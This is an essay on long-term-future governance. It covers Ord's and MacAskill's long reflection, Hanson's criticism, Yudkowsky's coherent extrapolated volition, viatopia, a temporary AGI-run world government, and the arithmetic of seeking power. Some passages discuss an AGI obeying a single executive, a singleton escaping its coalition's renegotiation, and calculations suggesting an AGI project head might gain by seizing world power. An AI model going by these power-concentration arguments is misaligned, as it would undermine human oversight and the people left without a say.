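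Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) divides humanity's future into three phases. In the first, people bring the risk of extinction and other irrecoverable disasters close to zero and keep it there. In the second, the long reflection, they work out what to do with the future. In the third, they act on their conclusions. Until then, they would avoid steps that might be irreversible, such as redesigning human biology.

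William MacAskill, who has also promoted the idea, explained the reason for it in a 2018 80,000 Hours interview, *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters*. He pointed out that Aristotle defended slavery despite being exceptionally clever and caring a great deal about ethics. People today are probably making mistakes just as bad, and would take them along if they settled the galaxy now. MacAskill imagined ten billion people debating what is valuable for 10,000 years. If civilisation lasts a billion years, that is the same proportion as about seven hours of an eighty-year life.

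Waiting has a drawback, because more galaxies move permanently out of reach each year. Ord estimates the annual loss at about one part in five billion, so a 10,000-year delay would lose about two millionths of what is now reachable.

MacAskill wants to begin with as few fixed assumptions as possible, even about how to do moral philosophy. Though sympathetic to moral realism, he said in another 2018 interview that it would be reckless to tell very clever machines to find out what is right and then do it (quoted in MichaelA, 2020, *Quotes about the long reflection*). He would rather the machines supply arguments, and perhaps new kinds of experience, and leave the judgement to people, at least at first.

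The long reflection might also show whether there is a moral truth. If some moral view is correct, MacAskill hopes that well-informed people with so much time would converge on it. If they didn't, he would be more doubtful that a moral truth exists. Agreement would be harder to interpret, because ten billion people in constant discussion influence one another.

In 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, the interviewer asked Ord whether the long reflection would just turn into politics. He admitted people would probably fight over it. He wants a consensus that people would still accept in a thousand years, not the terms on which today's powers would stop fighting. He hopes philosophers and other writers can make progress before anyone can act on the answers, while there is still little to fight over. If some disagreements proved intractable, he would accept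 the best available compromise.

Ord doesn't want a world state to run the long reflection, since such a state might become totalitarian or lock in bad values. He would prefer the fewest binding rules that could stop one or two countries from endangering everyone. But any institution that could keep every country and company from settling space for 10,000 years would be at least close to a singleton.

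### Hanson's criticism

Robin Hanson thinks the long reflection would need much more power than its supporters admit. In *Long reflection is crazy bad idea* (2021), he points out that many small choices add up within a few decades to changes that are extremely hard to undo. The spread of cars, for example, reshaped most of the world's cities. Preventing all such changes for centuries would take a far more intrusive authority than preventing a nuclear war.

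Hanson also argues that the long reflection would change the values it was supposed to examine. After centuries in a static world devoted to discussion, many people would come to think such a world was ideal. If ending it required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever.

Felix Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, adds that people might have to make the most important decisions before they could start reflecting on them. Ending the risk of nuclear war might take a world government, and MacAskill allows that the participants might first enhance their own intelligence. Yet the long reflection is supposed to decide whether to have a world government or alter human nature.

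Some people would also have a reason to leave early. If the first group to settle the galaxy could expect a huge prize, waiting would be worthwhile only if everyone else waited too. Stocker thinks only authoritarian institutions could hold everyone back. The best reply he finds is that powerful computers might finish the reflection in days, but someone would have to build them first and might make irreversible mistakes along the way.

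One reply to Hanson in the forum discussion *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* is that the long reflection could allow changes that are very hard to reverse, as long as they are reversible in principle. A response, apparently from Hanson himself, is that people could reverse almost anything except extinction with enough effort and coordination, so this rule would forbid very little.

A better rule would forbid only changes that stop later people from changing course. It would allow the spread of cars, because people in a city full of them can still argue about them and gradually get rid of them, even if that is hard. But it would forbid a constitution that machines enforce forever, because people's arguments could no longer change it. An authority enforcing this rule could leave fashion, language and most technology alone. It would still have to inspect a lot of laboratories and launch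 sites, but it would be much less intrusive than the one Hanson describes.

Another reply is that the alternatives are worse, since uncontrolled AI or ruthless competition could destroy everything people value. But one commenter points out that most of these dangers would arrive in the next century or two, and the long reflection would begin only after people had dealt with them. The philosopher Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA also quotes, similarly argues that if careful, open-minded altruists ever control the future, they will already have avoided most of the bad outcomes. He expects most future suffering to come from events passing a point of no return before such people are in charge.

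In the Future of Life Institute's *The Precipice* (2020), a podcast episode about his book, Ord himself said that slowing technology down would be extremely difficult in practice, because countries that held back would fall behind others. He doesn't recommend trying at present. The long reflection therefore depends on more coordination than humanity has yet achieved.

None of this addresses Hanson's worry that people would come to love the long reflection for its own sake. An end date might help. If the reflection stopped automatically unless a large majority voted to extend it, a small group could no longer prolong it. But people who expected to do well afterward would be tempted to stall until the deadline.

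### Asking what people would want

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed leaving most of the reflection to a machine. He suggested that a superintelligent AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had spent longer growing up together.

Yudkowsky begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside it. If the diamond is in box B, giving him box A doesn't really help him. Yudkowsky extends this to character with a second example, in which Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred, but also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill and hopes to outgrow it. The machine would predict that a better Fred would be horrified by the murder, and would not count it among the things Fred really wants.

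Such predictions can go wrong because Fred might become any of many different people, his wishes may contradict one another, and a much wiser Fred might want something that today's Fred finds incomprehensible. The machine would therefore act only where the predicted wishes of many people clearly agreed. LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* explains that where they didn't, the machine would keep options open instead of deciding for itself.

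A strong and settled wish of 10 per cent of humanity could outweigh a weak and confused wish of 60 per cent, so this is different from majority rule. Stopping something would also be easier than starting it. Suppose people's distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today can understand. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a poor reason to make people fill their lives with cheesecake, but a good reason to stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they have. If humanity's wishes were too chaotic to predict, the machine would ask a programmer what to do, or shut itself down.

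These rules would make it harder for the programmers to impose their own values, but the programmers would still decide whose minds the machine consulted and how much disagreement was too much. And if the machine left a question open, someone else might settle it. Suppose the people of two empires would disagree about religion however long they thought about it. Unless nearly everyone would want the machine to keep the peace, the empire with the larger army might settle the matter by force.

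In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom treats Yudkowsky's proposal as an example of indirect normativity, giving a machine a way to find out what to aim for instead of a list of aims. A list would contain the moral mistakes of the people who wrote it, and a superintelligence might be much better than they are at finding those mistakes. In a passage that Forethought quotes, Bostrom suggests that human brains may be so badly suited to philosophy that our most celebrated philosophers are like dogs walking on their hind legs.

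Another kind of indirect normativity would tell the machine to do whatever is morally right. This aims directly at moral truth, whereas Yudkowsky's machine looks for agreement and would find moral truth only if reflection led people to it. But if there were no moral truth, the machine would have nothing to aim for, and if there were one, the machine might have to do something nobody wanted. Bostrom also considers a compromise in which the machine would do what people would want on reflection, within the limits of what is morally permissible. In each case the machine would have to be extremely powerful, and people might not be able to tell whether it had found the right answer or made a mistake they couldn't understand.

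### Viatopia and a variety of societies

In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one example of "viatopia", a state of society that need not be ideal but puts people on course for a future close to the best possible. He thinks we can identify conditions that would help a society reach an excellent future without knowing what that future looks like, just as a teenager can see the point of a good education without knowing what she wants to do with her life.

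MacAskill wants to avoid both choosing a perfect society now and leaving the outcome to markets and rivalry between states. From Plato's *Republic* onwards, people have designed utopias that later generations found appalling. Karl Popper's alternative was to solve the most urgent problems one at a time. MacAskill thinks this is not enough when many huge problems arrive together, because people can't decide which to solve first without some idea of what they are aiming for.

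A viatopia would have things that are useful whatever its people want, such as wealth, scientific knowledge and the ability to avoid war. It would also keep many futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values, help better arguments win, and be stable enough that nobody could easily overturn it. MacAskill stresses that the list is provisional, and he doesn't yet explain who would govern. The demand for stability makes that question pressing, because someone would have to decide which institutions to protect from change, and later generations would find it hard to correct mistakes in them.

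Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately keep different societies within itself. He notes that other countries can limit the damage a bad state does, for instance by taking in its emigrants or setting a better example. Several societies under one government could restore some of these checks. If one province abolished prisons, the others could see whether crime rose.

Comparing provinces would probably reveal bad policies more easily than bad values. A province that taught women to be content with obeying their husbands might look peaceful and prosperous to its neighbours. Women who grew up there might learn that this teaching was wrong if they could read books from elsewhere and move away, but the singleton would have to protect their right to do both.

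Separate societies could also supply the independent evidence that a uniform singleton would lack. If ten societies had almost no contact for centuries and still reached the same moral conclusions, they could not have copied those conclusions from one another. But the agreement might come from how the singleton had set up all ten. The singleton would also decide how different they could be and what happened to any that rejected its authority. So Bostrom's suggestion offers more protection against a province's mistakes than against the central government's.

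### A temporary world government

*AGI and World Government*, a note by MacAskill and Rose Hadshar for Forethought, is more specific about who should be in charge at first. Its proposals address a scenario where the first AGI project outgrows every rival and becomes a de facto world government.

MacAskill and Hadshar think a private company is the least likely to reach that position, because its own government could step in. Rival countries might be able to stop a single government's project. A coalition would be harder to stop because it could include every country that makes essential parts for computer chips and would leave fewer strong opponents outside.

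They favour a coalition anyway, because a company's AGI might end up obeying its chief executive, who could then ignore the board. If a single government ran the project and became authoritarian, there would be no other members to object. They would restrict the coalition to democracies, partly because they doubt that the United States would give up enough power to join a global democracy. They also cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of people approved of government by the military or a strong leader, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join.

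Each member would have a fixed number of votes, so that no country could gain power by creating enormous numbers of digital citizens. Larger countries would have more votes, because under one vote per country, about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that fixed votes could eventually become very unfair if populations changed.

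They also want the arrangement to be explicitly temporary, with a binding agreement to renegotiate it after a set number of years. By then, people would have thought more about how to govern the world and would have AGI to help them. Their precedent is Intelsat, an international satellite organisation that began in 1964 under interim rules giving the United States about 61 per cent of the votes. The permanent rules that replaced them in 1973 reduced American control.

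But the United States could not have used Intelsat's satellites to disarm the other members. A coalition that had become a world government could cancel the renegotiation, and nobody outside it could object effectively. Its members might prevent this by training the AGI to stop obeying the board on a certain date. That would use a method of lock-in to keep the future open, and it would work only if no member could secretly retrain the AGI.

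Countries outside the coalition might be frightened enough to steal the technology, neglect safety in order to catch up, or attack the project. MacAskill and Hadshar therefore propose offering them large benefits and credible assurances that the coalition would respect their sovereignty. Such assurances seem hard to make credible, however, when the project might soon be able to break any promise.

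They hold these views weakly and call the note work in progress. They claim only that these features become more desirable if the first AGI project might turn into a world government, and accept that other considerations could outweigh this. The research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also treats it as an open question how to avoid authoritarianism after a successful AI project and how to work out what is morally good.

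### Who chooses the procedure

Each of these proposals requires someone to choose the procedure and make others accept it. A common objection is that a power struggle would therefore still decide the outcome.

Under Yudkowsky's proposal, neither of two rivals would gain much by building a machine first if each trusted the other's machine to consult all of humanity equally. But some people would still fight because they wanted more than an equal share, and others might fight because they thought reflection itself was dangerous. A believer who expects more knowledge to destroy people's faith, for example, will not want a machine to act on what people would want if they knew more.

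A power struggle could decide how a singleton investigates moral questions without deciding what it concludes. If two warring generals each founded a university, the mathematicians at both would prove the same theorems. Similarly, if people who start with very different values would converge after free inquiry, it matters less who wins, as long as the winner allows free inquiry and acts on the results. If they wouldn't converge, the conclusions will also depend on whom the winner consults and which intuitions the winner trusts.

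### Whether to seek power for oneself

Someone who expects little convergence might decide to skip the procedure, seize power and impose their own values. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Forethought's Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most people shouldn't draw this conclusion. They distinguish three scenarios, each of which assumes good conditions for reflection:

- **No convergence:** beings who start with different preferences almost never end up pursuing the same view of the good.
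- **Human convergence:** humans generally come to agree with one another, but aliens and AIs generally don't agree with them.
- **Broad convergence:** a fairly large share of humans, aliens and AIs come to agree.

Because Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that shared human preferences are precise enough for human convergence, they compare the other two.

On their figures, if there is no convergence, a woman who increased her share of the world's power a hundredfold, from a billionth to a ten-millionth, would gain about a millionth of the value she could achieve with total power. The value of the future would rise from a hundred-millionth of that amount to a millionth.

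Now suppose there is broad convergence. Moorhouse and MacAskill give humanity an 80 per cent chance of surviving, and assume that if it does, it will achieve 10 per cent of the best possible value. Raising the chance of survival by one in 100,000 would then add 0.00001 × 0.1, or one part in a million, which is about what she could have gained by seeking power. Raising the value of a surviving civilisation by about 1.2 parts in a million would add the same amount. Moorhouse and MacAskill think someone who devoted her life to either goal could do better.

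This is plausible but far from certain. If 10,000 people together reduced the risk of extinction by 10 percentage points, each would have reduced it by an average of one in 100,000. If they reduced it by only one point, each would have contributed a tenth as much, and seeking power would be the better option.

The comparison also leaves out how likely the two scenarios are. If no convergence were nine times as likely as broad convergence, she would have to do more than nine times as much good under broad convergence for work on that scenario to be the better choice.

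It also assumes that we can measure value on the same scale in both scenarios. The best future is the one she would want if there is no convergence, but one that many different minds would want if there is broad convergence. MacAskill says he cares more about what happens under broad convergence. If there is no convergence, he expects his considered preferences would be closer to common sense and less concerned with the whole cosmos. He and Moorhouse call this reason much more debatable. Someone who wanted a billion shrines to himself, whether or not anyone else came to agree, would have no reason to share MacAskill's preference.

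The argument is least reassuring about the people most likely to found a singleton. Moorhouse and MacAskill make an exception for anyone who could enormously multiply their own power. Suppose the head of a leading AGI project could raise her chance of ruling the world from zero to 1 per cent. Without convergence, she gains about one part in a hundred, 10,000 times as much as the woman in their example. To gain as much under broad convergence, she would have to raise the value of a surviving civilisation by 1.25 percentage points. She might manage that by insisting on a coalition and protecting free debate, because she would have unusual influence over what kind of singleton formed, but on these numbers sharing power isn't clearly the better choice for her.

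Governments could be tempted in the same way. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention variants of human convergence in which only people of the same nation or religion come to agree. A government that believed this about its own citizens, and already held a fifth of the world's power, might think it could make the future several times better by seizing the rest. But citizens who agree about schools and taxes may not agree on what to do with a galaxy, so the government might conquer the world for values that its own people would not share after reflection.
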